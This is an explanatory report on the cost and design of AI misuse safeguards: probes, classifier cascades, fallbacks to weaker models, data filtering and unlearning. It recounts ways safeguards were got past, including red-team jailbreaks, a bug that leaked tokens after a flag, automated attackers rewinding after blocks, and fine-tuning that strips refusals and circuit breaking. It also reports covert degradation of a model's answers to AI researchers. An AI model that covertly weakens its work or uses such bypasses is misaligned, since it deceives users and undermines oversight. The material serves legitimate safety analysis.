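z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −3 and one scores +9. The +9 token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 is −2.25, which gives about 10%. If all 16 tokens score +3, the average is +3 and the probability is 95%. Windows much longer than 16 tokens did worse, presumably because they dilute short harmful passages. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it then stores one number instead of 16.

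Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but an exchange that ends with weapons instructions may begin with an innocent question. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give innocent openings high scores. The researchers therefore weighted each token's error in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), so that the highest-scoring tokens dominate and low-scoring tokens count for almost nothing. The probe did best with both this weighting and the averaging.

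On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe performed nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. This somewhat eases the worry that a trick that defeats one classifier will also defeat similar ones.

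### The combined system

In the final design, a probe checks every exchange and escalates suspicious ones, which made up about 5.5% of traffic, to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then judges those exchanges by a weighted average of the two scores, 55% probe and 45% classifier. Ignoring the probe's own compute, this takes 5.5% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on every exchange, compared with 43% for the earlier cascade. This eightfold reduction matches the reported figure. The reduction from the original exchange classifier is about 40-fold, but that again includes the effect of newer models and better software.

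| System | Computing cost, previous pair = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1% if the system were applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. But the system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper to run, so the same classifier would add a larger percentage to that model's computing.

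The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on its verdicts. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured against the researchers' own version of the previous generation, which has a rate of 0.073% in the table. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. These rates come from different weeks and different guarded models, so the small differences between them may mean little. It is safest to conclude that refusals stayed low while the computation required fell sharply.

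Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of any system they evaluated, but one vulnerability is weak evidence for a ranking. If the final system were no better than the old pair, a result this good would still occur about one time in seven. The evidence for the newer designs as a group is stronger. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce so large an improvement less than one time in 20. This comparison is still rough because the researchers changed half the questions and raised the rewards along the way.

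Some attackers are also stronger than bounty hunters. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside it found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A classifier that needs little compute can still block many requests. The cyber safeguards on Fable 5, which frustrated security teams in the summer of 2026, use the same design, according to Anthropic's system card: a probe followed by a trained classifier. Fable 5's safeguards together probably add more than 1% to the compute needed, because the model also has classifiers for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model and for work on frontier AI development. A wide safety margin also makes the probe escalate more requests, which raises e.

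### Results from other laboratories

Google DeepMind independently reached similar conclusions. Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google drew on their findings for the probes it now runs in Gemini. Their best probes had about the same overall error as a Gemini model asked to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A system that used Flash only when the probe's result was inconclusive had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

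In their paper, a simple probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts, because a few harmful tokens barely changed an average over thousands of harmless ones. Training a better probe on long prompts solved this but made training 22 times as expensive. A cheaper solution was to average within windows of ten tokens and take the highest result. That probe missed only 3% of the long attacks, although it was trained on short ones.

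Disguised attacks remain a problem. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. The gap looks much smaller in the overall error score because a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as heavily as a miss. A developer more worried about misses would choose different weights, and might then find the probe's savings less worthwhile.

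Some monitoring still takes a lot of compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor on all external use in which the model operates tools, added "with significant compute cost". This monitor checks for misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the model itself, rather than misuse by its users, so a developer that also monitors for misuse needs compute for both. OpenAI gives no percentage to compare with Anthropic's 1%.

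### Costs outside the computing bill

An overhead of 1% does not include the work of the people who build, test and repair the system. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by taking staff away from their work on other teams. The company has since announced a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and has promised the US government staff time and computing for joint testing.

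Classifiers also need regular retraining. When the government objected to a reported bypass in June 2026, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks, and it blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. The August change to the biology rules took Anthropic several weeks. A probe works only with the activations of the model it was trained on, so each new model needs a new probe. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November.

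Prizes are only part of the cost of testing. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 in their 2025 programme, in which 183 active participants worked an estimated 4,720 hours. That is about $20 an hour, very little for skilled security work, because most attempts earned nothing. Top rewards later rose from $15,000 to as much as $35,000.

Prizes may also work less well as safeguards improve. For Fable 5, Anthropic ran a public bounty on a very similar set of defences. It drew about 100,000 attempts, or around 1,000 hours of effort, and produced two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. A private bounty on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic then switched to paying those testers by the hour, partly to keep them interested.

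Bounties cannot replace specialists either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got past Fable 5's safeguards on single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it partly got past them on longer tasks. The public contestants had no direct programming access to the model and could not rewind a conversation after a block. These limits make automated attacks much harder.

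Some failures come from the software around the classifier. In the 2025 programme, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. A developer has to test the whole service to catch such errors, and repeat the tests when the software changes.

### Whether smaller developers can afford it

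Computing costs grow with traffic, so small developers pay less, but staff and testing costs are almost as high for a small developer as for a large one. If a credible safeguards team costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $5 billion and 25% at one that earns $20 million.

One alternative is to buy a monitoring product. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post from the AI safety centre CeSIA, reports January and February 2025 tests of several such products, including Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit, Meta's Prompt Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo. The test set had 990 plainly worded prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreak techniques.

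The products did badly. Some detected the style of a jailbreak rather than harmful content, so they flagged a harmless recipe inside a jailbreak template and passed a plainly worded question about making a bomb. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories. General-purpose models did better with no special training when the testers asked them to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. NeMo, the best of the specialised products, itself relies on a general-purpose model.

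The comparison is a little unfair to products such as Prompt Guard, which are designed to detect jailbreaks rather than harmful topics. The harmless prompts may also have been too easy. One commenter on the post argues that general models tend to be overcautious when asked to judge harm, and that obviously harmless prompts would not reveal this. The tests are nearly two years old, and the vendors may have improved their products since. Still, a buyer in 2025 who trusted the vendors' descriptions would have had much less protection than expected.

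Using a general model as the monitor raises the computing cost again. The same commenter points out that having a model monitor itself roughly doubles it. According to the post's reply, a smaller model from the same family might add only about 10%, but this had not been tested. Sharma and colleagues estimate 23.7% for a similar arrangement, which suggests that 10% may be too low, at least for services with long prompts.

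Cascades and probes would reduce that bill, and both laboratories have published enough of their methods for others to copy the general approach. A company can train a probe if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, where it can read the activations. Companies that rent a closed model usually can't read them, but they get whatever safeguards the provider has built in. A small developer would find it harder to reproduce the evidence that the system works. The Anthropic system listed at 3.5 in the table takes little computing to run, but developing it took four designs and more than 1.6 million red-teaming queries.

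## After a flag: refusal, a weaker model or hidden limits

When a classifier scores a request above the threshold, the developer can refuse to answer, hand the request to a weaker model and tell the user, or give a deliberately worse answer without telling the user. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with all three responses, and within two days Anthropic announced that it would end the hidden one.

### What each response costs a harmless user

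A user whose request is refused gets no answer, but knows straight away and can reword the request or try another company's model. With a visible fallback to a weaker model, the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers, which for a simple question may be nothing. A hidden limit doesn't interrupt the work, but a programmer who mistakes weakened code for the best the model can produce may spend days looking for a fault in their own design.

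Attackers also benefit from knowing when a safeguard has stopped them. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task, and it restarted or rewound the conversation after each block. This method works only if the attacker can see the blocks, as it can when the model refuses or the system openly switches to a weaker one. With a hidden limit, the attacker gets only a poor answer, which could equally mean that the model is bad at the task.

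The choice of response also affects the best threshold, B / (B + H), because it changes both B, the cost of a wrong block, and H, the harm a block prevents. Suppose a refusal costs an honest user $1 of time and answering a harmful request does $1,000 of expected harm. The developer should refuse anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Now suppose falling back to a weaker model costs the honest user only 10 cents but gives an attacker an answer that does $100 of harm. The fallback prevents $900 of harm, so the threshold drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 900), or about 0.01%.

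A developer can therefore justify more false positives when each one disrupts users less. This helps explain how Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with a block on most biology. Anthropic called a fallback "a far better experience" than a refusal, and the company seems unlikely to have released a model that gave biologists no answer at all.

A fallback offers little protection when the weaker model is nearly as dangerous as the stronger one. Anthropic still uses classifiers to block a narrow set of requests about chemical and biological weapons outright on Fable and its other recent frontier models. The weaker model may also behave worse. In about 720 simulated investigations of Fable 5.1 with fallbacks switched on, Anthropic found small declines on several measures of good conduct, because the older models that took over were less well aligned. Those models were also less able to help an attacker,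 so the added danger is probably slight.

### Who sees the notice

In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 went automatically to Opus 4.8, and a notice named the model that had answered. Companies whose software called Fable through the API got a refusal by default, with a code for the type of flag. According to Anthropic's system card, they could write their own retry logic or opt in to an automatic fallback, and the response would record any use of the fallback.

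Notice of a switch between models went to whoever was connected to Anthropic, so someone using another company's app built on Fable would learn of it only if that company passed the notice on. A switch could also be easy to miss in Anthropic's own products. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer, and that testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

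How often fallbacks happen depends heavily on the task. Anthropic's early figure was that more than 95% of sessions had none. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, mostly on science questions. Anthropic recorded fallbacks in 20.9% of trials on the coding tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Fable is no longer the only model with a fallback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 also passes flagged cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 did.

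### Measuring the loss on one model

Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a difference between their scores on the same test comes from the safeguards or from chance. Anthropic's system cards allow several such comparisons.

| Test | Mythos | Fable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software engineering (version 5) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro, harder software engineering (version 5) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
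| OSWorld-Verified, operating a computer (version 5) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (version 5) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (version 5) | 45% | 42% | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (version 5.1) | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |

On most ordinary programming, the loss is too small to notice. The gaps on Terminal-Bench are larger, and the gap on version 2.1 is larger than simply substituting one model for another would produce. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7% on that version, 5.3 points below Mythos 5. If the flagged trials had been typical, giving 20.9% of trials to Opus should have lowered the score by about 1.1 points, but Fable lost 3.7.

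Part of the difference may be chance, since Mythos's score comes from 445 trials and could easily be off by a point or two. But there are also good reasons to expect a larger loss. The flagged tasks are presumably the ones most like hacking, where Mythos is furthest ahead of Opus, and Opus had to continue work that another model had begun.

Mythos 5.1 attempted each of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks ten times, and Fable 5.1 attempted each fifteen times. Each score has a standard error of between 1.6 and 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap is about twice its standard error. The real loss could be anywhere from almost zero to about ten points.

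If the 5.1-point estimate is right, it matters a good deal to a customer choosing between models, because the safeguards removed more than half of the new model's advantage over Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 52.3% on the same test, while Mythos 5.1 scored 8.6 points higher and Fable 5.1 only 3.5 points higher. The gap may have narrowed since then. Zeeb (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*, notes that the test used earlier and less precise cyber safeguards than the ones Anthropic released with the model.

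The loss also depends on which model takes over and what the user needs. In the September tests, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5. On HealthBench, which grades answers in conversations with patients, Opus 5 scored 67.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 66.7%, so someone asking about a symptom would lose nothing measurable. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, so a scientist whose analysis falls back to Opus 5 might be about 45% less likely to succeed.

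These comparisons say nothing about how OpenAI or Google routes flagged requests, or whether those companies tell the user.

### How a benchmark counts a blocked task

When a safeguard blocks a task, a tester can let the weaker model finish it, score it as zero, or leave it out. Letting the weaker model finish shows what someone gets in an app with automatic fallback. Scoring it as zero shows what a company gets with the API's default settings. Leaving it out gives an idea of what the model can do when no safeguard intervenes.

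The choice may barely affect an average but greatly change the result in one subject. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 both ways. When refusals counted as failures, the model's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond fell by more than 37 points.

Anthropic's own tables use different scoring methods for tasks where a safeguard intervened. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on such tasks. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Fable 5 also scored zero on them, but Opus models completed them for Fable 5.1. Fable's AutomationBench score rose from 17.1% to 31.4% between the two versions, and Zeeb points out that part of the rise comes from Fable 5's zeros.

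Letting Opus 4.8 finish blocked tasks probably accounts for a small part of Fable 5's rise of more than 14 points on AutomationBench. Opus scored 15.5% on the test in June, so if the safeguards had blocked a tenth of Fable 5's tasks, letting Opus finish them would have added about 1.6 points. The safeguards would have had to block nearly half of the tasks to account for even half of the rise, which seems unlikely on a test of business workflows.

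Safeguards also interrupted tasks outside laboratory work and hacking in Toolathlon, a test of office work, online shops and data analysis. Of 324 trials of Fable 5.1, 11 triggered a safety refusal, and the fallback model did some or all of the work. Classifiers ended another four trials completely, and Anthropic counted those as failures. These four failures lowered Fable 5.1's score by at most 1.2 points, so they don't fully explain why it finished 2.8 points behind Opus 5, which ran without classifiers.

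### Interruptions in long tasks

A fallback may affect only one answer in a chat, but it can affect everything that follows in an agent task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the trial after a flag, so a false alarm five minutes into a two-hour job would leave nearly all of it to the weaker model. If flags are equally likely at every step, the average flag comes about halfway through.

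Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. Switching to another model therefore reduces performance most on long tasks, which also have more chances to trigger a flag. If a company hasn't set up a fallback in the API, the job may stop. An agent left to run overnight could hit a false positive and do nothing until someone checks on it.

Pass rates on Agents' Last Exam suggested that safeguards had diverted about 15% of tasks. Its testers also saw Fable 5 switch models partway through tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts the share of refused tasks at about 35%, which is hard to reconcile with those pass rates. The higher figure may include tasks in which Fable still did most of the work. It is unclear what a "refused task" means when two models have worked on it.

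### The hidden limits of June 2026

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 described new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Fable's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever one of these classifiers caused a fallback. But the 319-page system card described another safeguard, not mentioned in the announcement, that applied to people building frontier language models. The card's examples of such work were pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training on many machines, and machine-learning chip design.

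*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), a blog post from the day after the launch, quotes the card's original wording: these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would answer the request itself, but less effectively, instead of passing it to another model.

The card named three methods for weakening the answers. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user never sees. A steering vector changes the model's activations:

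ψ′ = ψ + αv

Here ψ is the original list of activations, v is a direction associated with some behaviour, and α sets how strongly the activations are shifted in that direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of additional or selected weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so a developer could switch the change on only for flagged requests. The passage gave no measure of how much worse the answers would be.

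Hidden limits on a model's performance were difficult to build. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic describes as apparent distress in the model. The version Anthropic launched did not increase these signs of distress.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect is negligible for nearly all users but may not have been for the affected organisations. If they sent average amounts of traffic, the limits would affect around 30% of their requests by these figures. Large AI developers probably send much more than average, which would lower the share by an amount that can't be calculated from the estimate.

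Researchers began objecting on social media within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled to lose access to a tool for his work in an underhand way, and called the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes other researchers' concern that they had paid for tokens from a model that wasn't doing what they expected. Engadget also reports, incorrectly, that the documentation had not disclosed the restriction. The system card did disclose it, but the launch announcement did not.

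On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguards visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It revised the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests about frontier model development would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) welcomed the change but argued that Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. The company's tests of Fable 5.1 in September still included fallbacks for AI research and development.

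### Whether hiding a safeguard makes it narrower

Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said invisible safeguards can target a narrower set of requests, which let the company ship quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic also warned in its statement to Fortune that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

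The reasoning is partly sound. A developer needs a wide safety margin largely because attackers reword their requests until one gets through. If attackers can't tell which wording worked, rewording becomes slow and uncertain, and the developer can use a smaller margin.

But these targets were unusually well equipped to notice a hidden limit, because companies that train language models routinely measure the quality of code and training runs. If a limit cut Fable's success rate on such work from 80% to 60%, a team would need about 80 tasks that trigger the limit and 80 similar ones that don't to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop. A company could easily run that comparison, but a student with one failed experiment could not. In biology, attackers might be poorly equipped to notice, because they may be unable to check a weakened protocol without doing the laboratory work.

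Anyone could also learn from the system card that the limits existed, which gave competitors a strong reason to run the test. Keeping the limits entirely secret would have protected them better, but it would have been a much more serious deception.

Even if hidden limits produce fewer false positives, each one can waste far more of a researcher's time. If a researcher who sees a fallback notice loses five minutes, and one who unknowingly gets bad code loses a 40-hour week, the hidden false positive wastes 480 times as much time. If only one hidden false positive in ten does that much damage and the rest do none, the average loss is still 48 times as large. Anthropic published no false-positive rate for either version of the safeguard, so it is impossible to tell whether hiding it reduced false positives by anywhere near that factor.

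Hidden errors are also harder to correct. People complain about notices they think are wrong, and the developer can use those complaints to improve the classifier, but nobody can appeal a limit they don't know about. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives would have depended entirely on its own monitoring.

The warning about visible safeguards is plausible but equally hard to check. Making the limit visible gives attackers feedback, so Anthropic would probably widen the safety margin. Later in the year, the company reported reductions in blocking, but it broke them down only for biology and cybersecurity, so they do not show what happened to requests about AI development.

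### Trust and research results

A hidden limit can harm even users whose requests it never affects, because it changes what they can conclude from a bad answer. Suppose Fable normally fails 20% of demanding tasks, but fails 50% when limited. If the limits apply to 0.03% of requests, fewer than one failure in 1,000 happens under a limit, and an ordinary user can safely ignore the possibility. In an organisation where the limits apply to 30% of requests, about half of all failures happen under a limit. Researchers there could no longer tell whether an idea was bad, the model was bad or Anthropic had intervened. Users elsewhere couldn't be sure that their own requests were rarely limited.

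The safeguard would also make published results less reliable. A paper that compared models on machine-learning engineering might rank Fable too low. A team that used Fable's code to test a new training method might reject a method that works. Anthropic's stated reason for the safeguard was the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and outsiders trying to measure that speedup would be likely to underestimate it.

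Telling researchers when a weaker model has answered avoids most of these problems, because they can discard the affected runs or repeat them with another model, but it still leaves them with a less capable tool.

### Protecting the public or protecting the business

Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It acknowledged that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a classifier would stop the people most willing to break that rule.

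Many critics thought Anthropic was protecting its market. Goldman reports that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, and quotes Ball, who thought the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety as a cover for monopoly. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov likewise describes a model that sabotages its own work when a request might compete with its maker.

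Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that, whatever its motives, Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while denying the same help to others. The frontier would still advance, and power would become more concentrated. The restriction reduces risk only if slowing other developers prevents more harm than giving Anthropic a longer lead creates. People who trust Anthropic more than its rivals may accept that, but the classifier provides no evidence for it.

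The restriction's design fits both explanations. It targeted the work of large AI developers and, according to Anthropic, should not affect the vast majority of AI research, as one would expect of a measure against dangerous competitors. But as the system card describes it, the restriction made no exception for developers whose safeguards were as good as Anthropic's. Such an exception would make sense if Anthropic were concerned only about poor safeguards elsewhere, although it might struggle to verify which developers qualified.

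*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic is entitled to keep others from using its model to build frontier models, even if part of the reason is competition, and that the serious mistake was hiding the limits. Anthropic does seem entitled to restrict its own product this way. But its commercial interest is a reason to ask for stronger evidence of the safety benefit, because it gains from the restriction whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer.

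The distillation safeguard raises the same difficulty. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities to train competing models in authoritarian countries, and that the copies could be released without appropriate safeguards. A good copy could therefore defeat the purpose of Fable's classifiers, and it could also take Anthropic's customers.

Hidden limits would arguably have helped most against distillation. Someone copying Fable can use the fallback notices to find the answers that came from Opus 4.8 and remove them from the training data. If the limits had been hidden, the weakened answers would have stayed in and made the copy worse. Yet Anthropic made this safeguard visible from the first day. It may have had longer to make the distillation classifier robust, but its decision to let copiers see when they are blocked makes it harder to argue that the limits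 on frontier research had to be secret.

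## Building safeguards into the model, and the problem of open weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets it without the classifiers, fallbacks and identity checks that run on the developer's computers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It takes up 1.4 terabytes, and Forkast notes that anyone can copy the files and run them on machines with no outside connection. Moonshot cannot suspend those users' accounts or see what they ask.

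A developer that publishes weights can therefore prevent misuse only through what it does before publication. It can try to train the model to refuse to help attackers, or make it incapable of helping, and if neither works well enough it can keep the weights private. Any safeguard it builds in has to keep working after fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training, and ordinary companies routinely do it to adapt a model to their work.

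### Training a model to refuse

OpenAI has measured how easily someone can reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test run before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The researchers gave a near-final version extra reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with mild tuning the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA.

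The experiment also provides weak evidence that refusal training did not badly damage the model's reasoning. If it had, the model's GPQA score might have risen once the refusals were gone, but Wallace and colleagues report only that the model maintained its score. The evidence is weak because further training may not repair earlier damage. A proper test would train two copies of one model, one with refusal examples and one without, and give both the same mathematics, science and coding problems.

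The loss of answers through refusals is easier to see. On a set of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. Human experts score about 20% on this test, and the fine-tuned version beat them, so the zero did not measure the model's knowledge. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's test tasks, so its refusal training neither hindered defenders nor gave any protection there.

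### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, so that the model can't help with misuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied the filtering. They began with a list of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from papers on dual-use biology. Their strict filter removed every document that contained two or more of the terms. A gentler version sent those documents to a small classifier, which let some of them back in.

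Neither filter needed much computing. Building the classifier and running it throughout added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Because models can often guess the right answer from the wording of the choices, the researchers removed the most guessable questions. They also ran a version that never shows the model the choices side by side. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

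| Training data | Biothreat questions, choices shown | Biothreat questions, choices hidden | MMLU exam questions | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, then gentler filter in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the answer choices were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Their general ability hardly changed, and differences of a point or two may be noise.

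Specialists lose more than the general tests show. The strict filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. When a classifier was set to remove only documents it rated as probably dangerous, it removed 0.9%, which suggests that most of what the strict filter discarded was ordinary biology. WMDP-Bio also includes questions about which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells, which gene therapists need to know. A lower score on that test therefore reflects both a safety benefit and a loss to specialists, and the test cannot separate the two.

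The main appeal of filtering is that it resists tampering well. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology papers they had removed. According to the paper, attackers can usually undo other built-in safeguards within several hundred training steps, often fewer, while the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000.

That is a modest barrier in absolute terms, since the attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost $136 at $4 an hour each. Good training data is harder to get. The question set and its accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that genuinely dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. The need for such data is a much bigger obstacle for an amateur than for a state laboratory.

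Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. An attacker could give the model a search tool or a folder of papers. The researchers reply that someone who can find the right paper could often read it without a model's help. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the attacker struggles to combine facts from many papers, which a capable model can do for them.

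### How much has to go

Other experiments with filtering gave very different results, largely because the researchers removed very different amounts of material.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

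(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Performance did not drop significantly on tests of ordinary science, prose and code. When the researchers made the filter more aggressive, performance on harmless chemistry and biology fell first. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

They also found that a filter can do well in testing but fail in practice. A larger model, prompted to recognise harmful documents, did best on a test set of artificial examples. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data.

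OpenAI applied an existing filter for weapons content to gpt-oss's training data, which roughly halved the data from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the resulting model with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut, and found no substantial difference on biology tests. The remaining data presumably still contained most of the important facts.

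Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove all medical knowledge from a model while keeping its knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens in the training data, because an otherwise harmless document may contain a revealing sentence and a medical document may contain many harmless ones. The model either doesn't learn from a flagged token or sees a blank instead. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did.

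The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. On two medical exams the filtered models did little better than chance, and their written answers to health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct as those of unfiltered models. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on larger models.

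But removing all of medicine also makes the model useless to a doctor. The three studies and the gpt-oss comparison together suggest that light filtering gives little protection and that strong protection requires removing a whole field of knowledge. Nobody has publicly measured this tradeoff in a model as large as Kimi, which has about 1,500 times as many parameters as Rathi and Radford's largest. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that such studies are rare because they are expensive for academics, while companies that could afford them keep their training methods secret.

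Mistakes in filtering training data are also much harder to correct than mistakes in a classifier, which a developer can retrain in weeks. A developer that filters out too much has to train the main model again, or at least teach it the missing subject afterwards.

### Unlearning and resistance to retraining

Unlearning avoids that problem because it starts with a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues tested a leading method called circuit breaking, which adds small sets of trainable weights at several layers. If ψ is the model's original list of activations on some text and ψ′ the new list, the training aims for

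ψ′ = ψ on harmless text, and ψ′ · ψ = 0 on harmful text.

The second condition makes the new activations perpendicular to the old ones, which is meant to scramble the information that later layers would have used. This does not require retraining the model from scratch.

Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering against someone who only types prompts. It also worked when the answer was in the prompt, where filtering failed, so the two methods together covered more attacks than either alone. But fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, probably because the knowledge is still in the weights and circuit breaking only blocks access to it. Even fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, had this effect, so a company could remove the safeguard by accident while adapting the model to its own documents.

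Some researchers have tried to make models resist harmful fine-tuning by simulating the attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusting the weights until the attack fails. O'Brien and colleagues did not test the best-known version, TAR, which they describe as delicate and requiring a lot of computation. They cite earlier work in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Their own variant, which trains circuit breaking against disturbances to the activations, performed about the same overall as plain circuit breaking.

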